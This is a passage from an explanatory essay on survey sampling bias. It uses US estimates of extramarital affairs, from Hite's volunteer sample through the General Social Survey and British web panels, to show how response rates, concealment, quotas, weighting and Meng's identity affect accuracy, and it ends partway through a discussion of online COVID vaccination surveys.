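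*American Sexual Behavior* (Smith 2006) gives much lower national figures, with 5 percent of 15-year-old girls sexually experienced in 1970 and 26 percent in 1988. Among *Cosmopolitan* readers who were over 25 in 1980, and so had turned 15 by about 1970, 15 percent said they had had intercourse before turning 15. Compared with the 5 percent, this implies a response ratio of a little over 3. Some of the gap may come from adults misremembering their age or teenagers denying that they had had sex. Still, the comparison suggests that the magazine's sample overstated sexual experience in general, so it may well have overstated affairs too.

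### Thompson's review and the figure of one half

In 1983 a researcher named Thompson reviewed the available surveys and concluded that, among married Americans, the true rates of extramarital intercourse "seem to be at least 50% for married men", with the rate for wives "rapidly approaching the same level". Wiederman's *Extramarital sex* quotes this conclusion and points out that it rested on convenience samples from the 1970s and early 1980s. Reviewing many of these surveys together could not correct their bias, since surveys that recruit in similar ways can all be wrong by a similar amount.

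Thompson's claim about wives also required the response ratio to stay the same from one survey to the next. Newsweek (1993) noted that two volunteer surveys that year gave very different rates for married women. *The Janus Report* found that 26 percent had had affairs, and a survey of *Cosmopolitan* readers found 39 percent. Samuel Janus distributed his questionnaire through graduate students and left piles of it in doctors' offices. If the *Cosmopolitan* survey had come ten years after Janus's, the two would have looked like evidence that wives' affairs had increased by half in a decade.

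High estimates also appeared outside the journals. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Scorecard of Cheaters Is Fuller Than Ever* reported that "some experts" put the share of married people who had had affairs as high as 50 to 70 percent, but it named no survey. In 1990 the advice columnist Joyce Brothers claimed that half of married women had sex outside marriage, twice as many as a generation earlier. Smith mentions her claim while discussing the magazines, Hunt and Hite, and writes that there are probably more "scientifically worthless 'facts'" about extramarital relations than about any other human behaviour.

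### How Hite got her 4,500 replies

Shere Hite's *Women and Love* (1987) is the source of the 70 percent figure for wives. She distributed 100,000 questionnaires, many through organisations that she asked to pass them on to their members. Smith's *Sex Counts* lists church groups in 34 states, women's rights organisations in 39, and counselling and walk-in centres in 43, among others. Other women wrote in for a copy, apparently after reading her earlier books or seeing her interviewed. Hite received 4,500 replies.

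Smith thinks this route favoured feminists and women in difficult circumstances. The response also depended heavily on whoever opened the parcel at each organisation. A club secretary who threw the questionnaires away would have reduced her club's response to zero, and one who urged members to take part might have raised it considerably. Even well-run clubs would have supplied women of a particular kind, whom Regina Herzog, a survey researcher at the University of Michigan, described to Time as "joiners".

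The response rate was 4.5 percent, which Hite called almost twice the standard rate of 2.5 to 3 percent for questionnaires distributed in this way. Smith doubts that any such standard exists and suspects that the figure comes from direct mail, where it is the share of recipients who place an order or donate. A charity can do well on 3 percent because its donors don't need to resemble the other recipients, but a 4.5 percent response to a survey puts almost no limits on the rate being estimated. Suppose every questionnaire had reached a married woman, and 70 percent of those who replied reported an affair. The rate among all 100,000 women could then be anywhere from about 3 percent to almost 99 percent.

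The questionnaire had 127 essay questions, or more than 400 counting follow-ups, and Hite estimated that women spent an average of at least 4.4 hours on it. She told them to skip whatever they liked but did not report how many answered each question. The question on affairs also asked whether the partner knew, how the woman felt about the affair and what it was giving her. A faithful wife had little to write and could easily have skipped it, so the women who answered that question may have been even less typical than the 4,500 respondents as a whole.

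Unhappy women probably had more reason to answer Hite's questionnaire. Hite reported that 84 percent of women were not emotionally satisfied with their relationships. In a 1987 Harris poll of 3,000 men and women, cited by Time, 89 percent called their relationship with their partner satisfying. The questions differed, but hardly by enough to explain that gap.

Having too many unhappy women in the sample would raise its rate of affairs, though probably not to 70 percent by itself. Suppose that 11 percent of wives are dissatisfied and that 30 percent of them have had an affair, compared with 10 percent of satisfied wives. The true rate is then about 12 percent. If 84 percent of the sample is dissatisfied, the rate in the sample rises to 27 percent. To reach 70 percent, at least 64 percent of the dissatisfied wives would need to have had affairs, even if every satisfied wife had had one too.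 Either unhappiness and affairs are far more strongly correlated than in this example, or women who had had affairs were more willing to answer than equally unhappy women who had not, or the answers were miscounted.

Some evidence suggests that Hite's counts were unreliable. Her team copied the answers to each question onto a large chart and looked for patterns, and she wrote that the categories "more or less formed themselves". Smith thinks that without strict coding rules, a researcher with strong views could find almost any result in such material. Hite reported in one place that 74 percent of affairs are never discovered or openly recognised, and in another that 89 percent of married women keep theirs secret or are never found out. She also did not give the number of husbands covered by a table on how husbands reacted to the discovery, which Smith estimates was at most about 170.

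Smith also drew a random sample of 93 of Hite's tables that compare groups of women by age, income, race and so on. The most extreme groups differed by an average of only 3.25 percentage points, and he remarks that chance alone might well produce a larger gap. A rough calculation supports him for answers near 50 percent. If all 4,500 women answered a question and fell into six equal groups with the same true rate, the highest and lowest groups would typically differ by four to five points, and by more if fewer women answered. Hite's results also didn't show some differences that earlier research had established, such as the higher rate of spousal violence in some social classes.

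Other volunteer surveys also contradicted Hite's findings. *Time* reported that recent studies, including a new *Redbook* poll of 26,000 women, had shown little change from Kinsey's 26 percent. *Time* found some support for Hite in a *Glamour* poll of 800 women, in which the share who considered extramarital sex acceptable rose from 12 to 18 percent in a year. But approval is a poor guide to behaviour. In the 1994 General Social Survey, 56 percent of the women who had had an affair said extramarital sex was always wrong.

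### The match with the census

Hite's main evidence that her sample was representative was two pages of tables comparing it with the census and other sources. She argued that her respondents closely resembled American women in age, occupation, religion and most other characteristics. Several of the matches prove unsound on inspection, though Smith admits that the figures look impressive at first.

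Hite's worst comparison with the census is on income. Her questionnaire asked for a woman's total household income, but the census figures she set beside the answers were for women's own incomes. Nearly half of American households had more than $25,000 in 1985, but fewer than a tenth of individual women did. A normal sample of women reporting household income should therefore have reported much higher incomes than the census figures. Hite's matched them almost perfectly, so either her respondents came from unusually poor households or the numbers did not come from that question. She used four versions of the questionnaire and printed only one, so another version may have asked about personal income, though Smith considers this unlikely.

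Hite's figure for Hispanic women, 1.8 percent, was close to the 1.5 percent she gave for the census, but by the census's usual definition they made up a little over 6 percent of adult women. For age, she seems to have compared her almost entirely adult sample with all females, including infants. She apparently worked out where women lived from their postmarks. She also reported their party allegiance, although the printed questionnaire didn't ask about it. The one large mismatch she showed was in education, where her sample underrepresented women with no more than a high school diploma by 11.7 percentage points.

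Even accurate matches between Hite's sample and the population would have shown little about whether the sample was representative if she had produced them deliberately. Time reported that after the first 1,500 replies, she compared the respondents with American women in general and then looked for more women to fill the gaps. Remarks in the book also suggest that she may have weighted the answers to fit the census. Either procedure makes the sample resemble the population on the characteristics the researcher chose, even if the respondents differ from other women in other ways.

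A sample that perfectly matches the population on age, income and region can still be biased if willingness to answer depends on having had an affair. Suppose half of all wives are under 40, 15 percent of each age group have had an affair, and in both groups those wives are 13 times as likely to reply as the others. The sample will have the right balance of ages, but it will show affairs among 70 percent of wives in each group and overall. Adding more women from either group by the same method would not change the figure.

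Hite's own tables make the census comparison even less useful. If a typical answer differed by only about three points between the most extreme groups, changing the mix of those groups could move the overall result by at most about three points. A sample with far too many young women, or far too few poor ones, would have given nearly the same percentages, so getting the mix right could not have corrected an error of 50 points.

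### Hite's case for her method

Hite argued that random sampling would have made her research impossible, partly because she could not have guaranteed anonymity. Smith replied that national probability surveys had already covered homosexual behaviour, alcoholism and drug addiction, the last with urine tests. Those surveys show that people chosen at random will cooperate on sensitive subjects. They do not fully answer Hite, because they offered confidentiality rather than anonymity, so the researchers knew who took part but promised not to tell. Janus similarly argued in Newsweek that people are more truthful on an anonymous form than face to face.

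They may well be right, but anonymity reduces reporting error, not selection bias. Surveys of random samples can also get much of the same benefit. The General Social Survey, for example, asked people about affairs on a paper form that they sealed in an envelope before handing it back.

Hite's second argument was that random sampling would have ruled out essay questions. Smith answers that about a sixth of the attitude questions in the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, let people reply in their own words. But those questions required far less than four hours of writing, and few people picked at random would have finished Hite's questionnaire. In *Women in Pain*, published in the London Review of Books, the novelist Hilary Mantel defended the essay format and thought critics had attacked Hite's method "rather unfairly".

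However the women entered the sample, essays from a few hundred wives explaining why they had affairs can reveal motives that a yes-or-no question would miss. Bernard Apfelbaum, a psychologist who supported Hite, told *Time* that her respondents might be unusual but were "giving voice to a problem in ways other women cannot". Hite made a similar point when she said "you can't quantify love", but she filled her book with percentages. When *Time* asked about the science, she said, "It's 4,500 people. That's enough for me."

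Finally, Hite claimed that true random samples do not exist and that the social sciences were moving towards methods like hers. Smith calls her criticisms extreme at best. Hite was partly right about random samples, since some of the people selected always refuse. But Herzog said that she and her colleagues get nervous when fewer than 70 percent of people respond, and Hite's response rate was 4.5 percent.

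## The household surveys of 1988 to 1994

The AIDS epidemic gave American researchers a practical reason to ask randomly chosen people about sex. In 1988 NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, added a few questions about sexual partners to its General Social Survey. The National Health and Social Life Survey of 1992 was mainly about sex. Smith (1989) wrote in *Adult Sexual Behavior in 1989* that political opposition was holding up such research, and private foundations, including Ford and Rockefeller, paid for the 1992 survey. Both surveys found far lower rates of extramarital sex than Hite or the magazines had, but they depended on what people were willing to admit.

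### From addresses to people

NORC describes the frame of the General Social Survey as a stratified, multistage area sample of households in the continental United States. Researchers sort the country into types of area, draw some areas at random, then draw smaller areas within those, and then addresses. They know each household's chance of selection at every step, and people cannot join the sample by writing in for a questionnaire. According to NORC's 1996 doorstep script, interviewers told residents that their address had been selected for the survey, often after the residents had received an advance letter.

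The interviewer questioned one adult at each address, so a woman who lived with her husband was half as likely to be selected as a woman who lived alone. The unweighted sample therefore contains too many divorced women, who report more affairs than average, and too many elderly widows, who report fewer. The net effect on the rate is probably small, and weighting can correct it.

The 1992 survey used a similar design. It gave every household an equal chance of selection, then added 273 people from a second sample to increase the number of Black and Hispanic respondents (Laumann, Gagnon and colleagues, *National Health and Social Life Survey, 1992*, 2008). Of 4,369 eligible people selected, 78.6 percent took part. The survey covered only people aged 18 to 59 who lived outside institutions and could complete an interview in English.

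*Americans and Their Sexual Partners*, by Greeley, Michael and Smith, reports that 77.3 percent of the people selected for the 1988 General Social Survey gave an interview. At the end of the interview, the interviewer handed over a short form about sex. People filled it in themselves and sealed it, and the interviewer sent it back unopened. The form was answered by 93.9 percent of those interviewed.

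These two rates mean that nearly 73 of every 100 people selected answered the questions about sex, which limits the error that refusals could cause. If the same share answered in the 1994 survey, in which 11.6 percent of ever-married women reported an affair, the true rate would be about 8 percent if none of the women who refused had had an affair, and about 36 percent if all of them had. Refusals alone therefore could not have hidden a true rate of 70 percent.

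The actual error from refusals is probably much smaller. Smith (2003), in *A Methodological Analysis of HIV Risk Behavior*, looked at people who gave an interview between 1988 and 2002 but did not complete the form about sex. Many of them had been uncooperative throughout, refusing to give their income or answering "don't know" to questions unrelated to sex. Only one of eight tests found a significant relationship between people's views on sexual permissiveness and whether they completed the form. Older people were less likely to complete it, which may have made the survey's rates slightly too high, since people over 70 report few affairs.

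Smith could not make the same comparison for people who never gave an interview, who averaged 24 percent of those selected over these years. They may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. But most of them were refusing a 90-minute interview about American society in general, and few could have known that it ended with questions about sex. Magazine readers, by contrast, knew that a sex questionnaire was about sex when they decided whether to fill it in.

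### What the surveys found

| Survey | Ever-married people covered | How they answered about affairs | Men, ever | Women, ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Health and Social Life Survey, 1992 | Aged 18 to 59 | Self-completed form | 24.5% | 15.0% |
| General Social Survey, 1994 | Aged 18 and over | Sealed paper form | 22.7% | 11.6% |
| General Social Survey, 2000–2016 | Adults | Self-completed form, on laptops from 2002 | About 21% | About 13% |
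| General Social Survey, 2021–2022 | Aged 25 to 54 | Online and mixed methods | 11% | 14% |

The rates for women in the first three rows are close together, with the highest odds only 1.3 times the lowest. Hite's 70 percent and the 26 percent in *The Janus Report*, both from volunteers, differ by a factor of 6.6 in odds.

Age probably explains part of the remaining difference. The 1992 survey left out people over 59, and in Smith's 2006 figures the lifetime rate was 20 percent for people in their forties but 9.5 percent for those aged 70 and over. Either earlier generations were more faithful, or they are less willing to admit to affairs.

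Other polls of the period gave similar results. The Roanoke Times' *Most Spouses Never Cheat, Researcher Says* (1993) mentions a 1993 survey in which 21 percent of men and 13 percent of women reported an affair. *Extramarital sex* describes a 1994 telephone poll for *Parade* magazine in which 19 percent of married men and 15 percent of married women reported one.

Smith's best estimate is that about 3 to 4 percent of married people have another partner in any one year. The 1992 survey found 3.8 percent, and the 1994 General Social Survey's rates for husbands and wives combine to just under 3 percent. The 1989 survey found only 1.5 percent, but Smith found no significant change in marital fidelity between 1988 and 1989. The 1989 figure led some writers to ask whether having several partners was a "disappearing practice" among married Americans, but the numbers were too small to support that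 idea. In the 1988 survey, about 3 percent of the 740 married respondents, or 22 people, reported more than one partner. If the 1989 survey had a similar number of married respondents, 1.5 percent would be about 11 people.

Several of these annual rates also come from counting sexual partners rather than affairs, which can misclassify people. A newlywed who had slept with someone else ten months earlier, before meeting her husband, counted as unfaithful because she had two partners in the year. A husband who slept only with his lover that year had one partner, so he counted as faithful. To identify such husbands, the 1994 General Social Survey asked whether one of the partners was "your husband or wife or regular sex partner", but a man whose regular partner was his lover could truthfully say yes.

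The newest figures cover a narrower range of ages. In *Men With Prestigious Jobs Are More Likely to Cheat*, Wang finds that among ever-married people aged 25 to 54, the lifetime rate fell from 17 percent in 1991–1998 to 14 percent in 2010–2018 and 13 percent in 2021–2022. The decline was mainly among men, from about one in five to 11 percent, while the rate for women changed little. The latest difference between men and women is not statistically significant. Wang warns that the trend is harder to interpret because the survey switched from in-person interviews to online and mixed methods in 2021 and 2022. Without an interviewer in the room, people may be more candid, and different people may agree to take part.

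Chance or an unusual sample is unlikely to produce such similar lifetime rates across the surveys, but people could be lying in the same way in all of them. Greeley and colleagues were somewhat reassured by a 1986 British survey that found similar numbers of partners. But British and American husbands have much the same reasons to hide an affair, so both surveys could understate the true numbers by a similar amount. Greeley and colleagues also suggested that talk of open marriage and "the new permissiveness" might tempt people to exaggerate.

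### Other people in the room

In the 1992 survey, 21 percent of respondents had a child, a spouse or someone else in the room during the interview. Of those interviewed with a spouse or sex partner present, 5 percent reported more than one sex partner in the past year, compared with 17 percent of those interviewed without a partner present. *Extramarital sex* raises the possibility that a partner's presence discouraged honest answers.

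Much of this gap could exist even if everyone told the truth. The people interviewed with a partner in the room all had partners, and many were married, while the people interviewed without one included everyone who was single. In the 1988 General Social Survey, about 3 percent of married people reported more than one partner in the past year, compared with 36 percent of people who had never married. In a group with equal numbers of each, nearly 20 percent would report more than one partner.

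The rate for married people in the 1992 survey also suggests that the two groups differed in marital status. The reported rate was 3.8 percent among all married respondents, whether or not anyone was listening, lower than the 5 percent among people with a partner in the room. This makes 17 percent a poor guess at what people with a partner in the room would have said in private. It does not rule out concealment, because the 5 percent includes unmarried couples, who tend to report more partners.

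A better comparison would be between married people interviewed with their spouse present and married people interviewed alone. Even this would be inconclusive, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *Why were there three?*, a study of who has a partner present at interviews, found that people without jobs and people of lower social status are more likely to have their partner with them. If either trait is associated with having more or fewer affairs, that would also make the rate of affairs differ between the two groups.

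A 1970 study by Johnson comes closer to isolating the effect of a spouse's presence. Husbands and wives who completed a questionnaire in the same room were less likely to report affairs than those who completed it in separate rooms. Everyone in the study was married, so marital status cannot explain the difference. Unless the couples chose whether to share a room, the most likely explanation is that some people hid affairs because their spouse was nearby.

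The effect on the 1992 survey's lifetime rates must have been fairly small, however. The Guttmacher Institute notes that people reported whether they had ever had extramarital sex on a form they filled out themselves, after the face-to-face questions. Even if everyone who had company during the interview denied their affairs on the form, and they were as likely as everyone else to have had one, the true rate among women would be about 19 percent instead of 15, or a little higher because women had company more often than men did.

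### The same women, asked twice

Whisman and Snyder (2007), in *Sexual infidelity in a national survey of American women*, measured concealment more directly. They used a national sample of 4,884 married women who answered questions both face-to-face with an interviewer and on a computer. In this sample, 1.08 percent (about 53 women) told the interviewer they had been unfaithful in the past year, while 6.13 percent (about 299 women) reported it on the computer. If everyone who told the interviewer also reported it on the computer, then 82 percent of the women who reported infidelity on the computer had kept it from the interviewer.

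For Hite's figure of 70 percent to be correct, about 82 percent of the unfaithful wives in the 1994 General Social Survey would have had to conceal their affairs. But the women in that survey answered on a sealed form, and some women who would not admit an affair aloud will admit it on paper.

People may still conceal more on paper than on a computer. Smith's 2003 report cites a survey of males aged 15 to 29 in which 0.7 percent said on a paper form that they had ever had sex with a prostitute, compared with 2.5 percent on a computer with recorded questions. On the General Social Survey's 1994 form, 1.7 percent of wives reported an affair in the past year, also well below Whisman and Snyder's 6.13 percent. If women underreported lifetime affairs on paper to the same extent, their true lifetime rate would be about 42 percent instead of 11.6.

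The later history of the General Social Survey makes it unlikely that women concealed nearly three-quarters of their lifetime affairs on the paper form but would have reported them on a computer. If they had, the rate should have risen sharply after NORC put the form on laptops in 2002. Yet the nine surveys from 2000 to 2016 that the University of Colorado Boulder describes give about 13 percent for women. A steep fall in actual infidelity could have offset the greater candour, but only if it had come at the same time and almost exactly cancelled the increase in reporting. This comparison cannot detect women who would deny an affair both on paper and on a computer.

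The 6.13 percent figure may also be somewhat too high. If 2 percent of faithful wives pressed the wrong key, or counted a partner from before the wedding, their mistakes would account for almost a third of the figure. Such errors matter more when a trait is rare, because nearly everyone in the sample lacks it and could be counted by mistake. The same applies to using an automated classifier to find rare misuse in a large set of conversations.

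Concealment also affected which women seemed most likely to have affairs. Whisman and Snyder tested nine possible predictors of infidelity, and for four of them the strength of the association depended on whether they used the interview or the computer answers. Brecher had argued that researchers can learn about such associations even from a sample too flawed to give a national rate. In this study the sample was good, but the way researchers asked the question still changed some of the associations.

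### People outside ordinary households

Men consistently report more sexual partners than women do, and some critics have taken this as proof that sex surveys cannot be trusted. If a population has equal numbers of men and women, and nobody has partners outside it, both sexes must have the same average number of opposite-sex partners, because each new pairing adds one to both totals. In the 1988 General Social Survey, heterosexual men reported an average of 1.84 partners in the past year and heterosexual women 0.98. Richard Lewontin used such differences as his "prime example" of people lying when he reviewed the book about the 1992 survey, according to a 1995 letter to The New York Review of Books.

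Men's and women's reported numbers of partners can also differ if the sampling frame leaves out women with very many partners. The University of Washington's *Study explains discrepancy in number of sexual partners* (2000) describes work by Devon Brewer and colleagues, who point out that household surveys usually exclude the motels, rooming houses and homeless shelters where women working as prostitutes tend to live. When they allowed for these women's partners, the difference disappeared.

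Smith calculated that a few missing women could account for most of the difference. Men in the 1988 survey reported 1.68 times as many partnerships as women, after an adjustment for the larger number of women in the population. Adding one woman with 200 partners to the sample of about 800 women would reduce that ratio to 1.34, and adding a second would reduce it to 1.11.

He nevertheless doubted that missing prostitutes explained most of the gap. If they did, prostitutes would account for 31 percent of the partners men reported. But when he removed the partners men had identified as prostitutes, the men's average fell only from 1.84 to 1.81. The men would have had to describe almost every prostitute they visited as a date, a friend or some other kind of partner. Brewer thought men were reluctant to acknowledge such partners. Smith thought it most plausible that the surveys missed some prostitutes,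 that women understated how many partners they had and that men exaggerated.

British data later gave more support to the reporting explanations. *Why Do Men Report More Opposite-Sex Sexual Partners Than Women?* (Mitchell, Mercer and colleagues, 2018) used a household survey of 15,162 people, in which men reported an average of 14.1 lifetime partners and women 7.1. Capping the most extreme answers, at 110 for men and 50 for women, reduced the gap from 7.0 partners to 5.5. Men were more likely to estimate their totals, while women were more likely to count, and adjusting for this reduced the gap to 3.2. A further adjustment for attitudes to casual sex and infidelity reduced it to 2.6. Leaving out the partners men said they had paid reduced the capped gap only from 5.5 to 5.1.

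This was only a partial test of Brewer's explanation, because it could remove only the partners whom men admitted to paying. Mitchell and colleagues would have expected about 26 sex workers among the 8,530 women in the sample. The survey did not ask women whether anyone had paid them for sex, so nobody knows how many took part. Capping women's answers at 50 would also have removed most of the partners of any sex worker who answered accurately.

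The gap between men's and women's answers in the General Social Survey was mostly among unmarried people. In 1988 married men reported an average of 1.29 partners and married women 1.10, a difference that was not statistically significant, while unmarried men reported 2.67 and unmarried women 0.86. The small gap among married people is only modest evidence that they reported extramarital sex honestly, because the spouse makes up most of a married person's total and a few concealed affairs would hardly change the average.

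A survey that misses sex workers can distort the average number of partners per woman, because each sex worker may have hundreds. The share of women who have had an affair is less affected, because each woman counts only once. Adding two unfaithful wives to a sample of 800 raises that share by about a quarter of a percentage point, however many partners they had.

Household surveys also miss prisoners, whom Kinsey had sought out, as well as soldiers in barracks and residents of nursing homes. According to census-style counts in Smith's 2003 report, about 3.2 million men and 2.6 million women lived in institutions or other group quarters in 1980, roughly 4 percent of adult men and 3 percent of adult women. Even if all of them had married and had affairs, including them would raise the General Social Survey's lifetime rates by only three or four percentage points.

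## Whether quotas, weights or size can repair a volunteer sample

Sending interviewers to randomly chosen addresses is slow and expensive, so market researchers often use volunteer web panels instead. Panel members sign up to answer surveys, usually for small payments or points. The companies that run the panels know that volunteers may differ from the public. They can limit how many people of each kind take part, or give some answers more weight. They can also collect far more answers than most household survey budgets allow.

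### Quotas on web panels

*Nonprobability Web Surveys to Measure Sexual Behaviors and Attitudes* (Erens, Burkill and colleagues, 2014) compared volunteer panels with Natsal-3, the third British National Survey of Sexual Attitudes and Lifestyles. Natsal-3 is the household survey of 15,162 people in which men reported twice as many lifetime partners as women. Of the people selected for it, 57.7 percent took part. The team put about 130 Natsal-3 questions to volunteers aged 18 to 44, in four web surveys of about 2,000 people each, and compared their answers with those of the 8,969 Natsal-3 participants of the same ages.

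All four surveys used quotas. A quota is the number of people of a given kind that a survey company will accept, so once it has enough married women in their thirties, it turns the rest away. Two surveys had basic quotas for age, region and whether people lived with a partner. The other two had tighter quotas, which also covered characteristics associated with sexual behaviour in Natsal-3. One added the age at which people left education and whether they lived with anyone under 18, and the other added education, household size, how often people drank and what they thought of same-sex relationships.

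| Web survey | Men: estimates that differed, out of 35 | Men: average odds ratio | Women: estimates that differed, out of 35 | Women: average odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, basic quotas | 26 | 1.98 | 26 | 1.51 |
| Company B, basic quotas | 25 | 1.62 | 18 | 1.32 |
| Company B, tighter quotas | 26 | 1.57 | 24 | 1.40 |
| Company C, tighter quotas | 25 | 1.70 | 25 | 1.44 |

In the table, an estimate counts as different if its gap from Natsal-3 was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about two such gaps in 35. Each odds ratio is the larger odds divided by the smaller, so 1 would mean perfect agreement. One of the largest gaps was in the share of men with a same-sex partner in the past five years, which was 3.0 percent in Natsal-3 and between 7.9 and 12.9 percent in the web surveys. If Natsal-3 was right and everyone answered honestly, these men were roughly three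 to five times as likely as other men to end up in a web sample.

The tighter quotas helped little. Erens and colleagues compared each of the two surveys that used them with the average of the two basic surveys, and found a significant overall improvement only for men in Company B's survey, from 1.80 to 1.57. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the quotas, because the 1.80 includes Company A's panel, which did worst for men. Company B ran both kinds of survey on the same panel, and between its basic survey and its tighter-quota survey the men's average fell only from 1.62 to 1.57, while the women's rose from 1.32 to 1.40.

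The companies also struggled to fill the tighter quotas. Companies B and C had hundreds of thousands of members, but neither could find enough people who had left education before they were 17, and both had to relax their targets. The early leavers they did find, who answer web surveys for points, may not have much in common with other early leavers.

Selection probably accounts for much of the gap between the web surveys and Natsal-3, though some of the differences could have come from people being franker on the web. Natsal-3 participants also typed their answers to the most sensitive questions into a computer, yet the web surveys still differed from Natsal-3 on 10 to 13 of those 18 questions for men and 8 to 11 for women. The web samples were also further from official statistics on characteristics such as housing, ethnicity and driving licences, and few people have a reason to lie about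 a driving licence. Across six such characteristics, the average odds ratio for men was 1.14 in Natsal-3 and between 1.86 and 2.39 in the web surveys.

### What refusers are like

Researchers need information about the people who did not answer to see how selection works. Michael Dunne and colleagues had it for a sex survey of Australian twins, and published their comparison in 1997. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sexual Orientation and Its Correlates* (Bailey, Dunne and Martin, 2000) describes the survey. In 1992 the researchers asked 9,112 twins who had completed a health questionnaire whether they would be willing to receive an explicit one about sex. Twenty-eight percent refused, 54 percent completed it, and 18 percent agreed but never sent it back. The twins had also given interviews for unrelated research between 1988 and 1994, so the researchers knew a good deal about those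 who refused.

Participants had more liberal sexual attitudes than refusers, were keener on novelty and less cautious, and had first had intercourse younger. They were also more likely to have been sexually abused as children. These differences were in the direction Maslow had suspected among Kinsey's volunteers, but they were small, and the researchers concluded that the survey probably did not seriously misrepresent sexual behaviour. *Sources of Sampling Bias in Sex Studies*, the 1957 test on engaged couples, had also found little difference between volunteers and refusers.

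Such differences matter more when more people are missing. The error in a rate equals the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the difference in rates between those who answered and those who did not. If 20 percent of the twins who answered had some trait, and 15 percent of the other 46 percent had it, the survey's estimate would be 2.3 percentage points too high. When 2,000 volunteers stand in for a whole country, almost everyone is missing, so the same difference would produce an error of nearly five points.

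Like the study of engaged couples, however, the twin study left out people who avoid research, since everyone in it had already joined a volunteer register and filled in a long health questionnaire. *Predictors of Participation for Sexuality Items in a U.S. Population-Based Online Survey* (Roath, Chen and Kolacz, 2023) came a little closer to the general public by using 476 members of a panel that NORC had recruited at random. They joined a mental health study without knowing that it would include questions about sex, and 69 percent agreed to answer those questions when given the choice. Of people with a history of sexual abuse or assault, 77.2 percent agreed, compared with 65.6 percent of the rest, a response ratio of 1.18. Counting only those who agreed would raise the apparent share with such a history from 28.6 percent to about 32 percent.

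Response ratios this close to 1 reduce the concern about people who join a survey and then skip its section on sex, but they provide little evidence about who joins a commercial web panel.

### How weighting works

Weighting adjusts the sample after people have answered. Suppose that 40 percent of married people are graduates, and that 10 percent of the graduates and 25 percent of the others have had an affair. The true rate is then 19 percent. A thousand volunteers answer a survey, and 800 of them are graduates.

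| | Share of population | Number who answer | Weight | Report an affair, if affairs do not affect who answers | Report an affair, if those who had one are three times as likely to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 40% | 800 | 0.5 | 80 | 200 |
| Others | 60% | 200 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| Unweighted rate | | | | 13% | 30% |
| Weighted rate | | | | 19% | 40% |

To weight a sample, the researcher looks up each group's share of the population and divides it by the group's share of the sample. Graduates are 40 percent of the population but 80 percent of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Non-graduates are 60 percent of the population but 20 percent of the sample, so each gets a weight of 3. The weighted rate is the total weight of the people who report an affair, divided by the total weight of everyone in the sample.

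If affairs do not affect who answers, the 80 graduates count as 40 and the 50 others as 150, for a total of 190 out of 1,000, which is the true rate. If people who have had affairs are three times as likely to answer as others in their group, the same weights give 40 percent, which is further from the truth than the unweighted 30 percent. Weighting makes this estimate worse because it corrects only the surplus of graduates, which had lowered the rate and partly offset the surplus of unfaithful people.

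Weighting therefore removes the bias only if, within each group, the people who answer resemble those who do not. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. Dividing people into finer groups helps if the new characteristics account for the link between having an affair and answering. Otherwise it only makes the sample look more like the population, as matching to the census did for Hite's sample. Researchers cannot check the assumption from the answers alone, because they would also need data on the people who did not answer.

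Weights also reduce precision, because a few people count for a great deal. A standard formula adjusts the sample size for this by dividing it by one plus the variance of the weights, when the weights average 1. In the example the variance is also 1, so the thousand answers are only as precise as 500 equally weighted ones. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for correcting such samples, points out that this adjusted size does not account for any remaining bias.

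Because weighting can make estimates less precise, it can seem to remove a bias that is still there. Before Roath and colleagues weighted their data, people with a degree were 1.22 times as likely to answer the sex questions as people who had never been to college, a statistically significant difference. After weighting, the ratio had fallen only to 1.18, but the estimate was noisier and the difference was no longer significant.

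More elaborate methods rest on a similar assumption. In propensity weighting, researchers combine a web sample with a reference survey, estimate how likely each kind of person is to be in the web sample, and give less weight to the kinds most likely to be in it. *An evaluation of whether propensity score adjustment can remove the self-selection bias* (Copas, Burkill and colleagues, 2020) describes the evidence for this method as mixed. The weighting can use only characteristics that both surveys recorded, and these may not include whatever led people to volunteer.

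### Meng's identity

Meng's 2018 rule, that the error of a sample average is a covariance divided by the fraction of the population sampled, is better known in another form:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that answered the survey, and ρ (rho) is the correlation, across the whole population, between answering and having the trait. The trait's standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures how much people vary in it. For a yes-or-no trait with true rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is at most 0.5.

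The two forms are equivalent because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by both variables' standard deviations. Whether someone answers is a yes-or-no variable with a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)), and dividing that by f gives the square root in the formula. The identity is exact however the researcher obtained the sample.

In a simple random sample, only chance links answering with the trait, so ρ is typically around 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. When the sample, n, is a small part of the population, the formula then gives an error of about σ/√n, the usual result that precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population. Among volunteers, ρ depends on why people answer, and it need not be smaller in a large country than in a small one. The error then depends on the fraction of the population that answers, and even a very large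 sample is a small fraction of a large country's population.

Like the response ratio, ρ cannot be estimated from the sample alone, as *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* notes. For COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, researchers had an outside figure because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

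*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical number of answers | Whom it invited | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Random samples of active Facebook users | 17 points |
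| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | Random sample of households with a known email address or mobile number | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | Members of a panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

The two large surveys invited people at random, so they were more careful than a magazine questionnaire. But their sampling frames left people out, and many people who were invited did not reply. The Household Pulse got about 75,000 answers from roughly a million invitations.

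There are about 255 million American adults, so Delphi-Facebook's weekly sample was about a thousandth of the population, and the square root in Meng's formula is about 32. With σ close to 0.5, an error of 17 points requires a ρ of only about 0.011 (ignoring the survey's weights, which change it a little). That is still more than 150 times what chance would typically produce in a random sample. A ρ this small can also reflect a large difference in behaviour. If the true rate was 60 percent and the survey found 77, vaccinated people were 2.2 times as likely to answer as unvaccinated people. The correlation is small because hardly anyone in either group answered in any one week.

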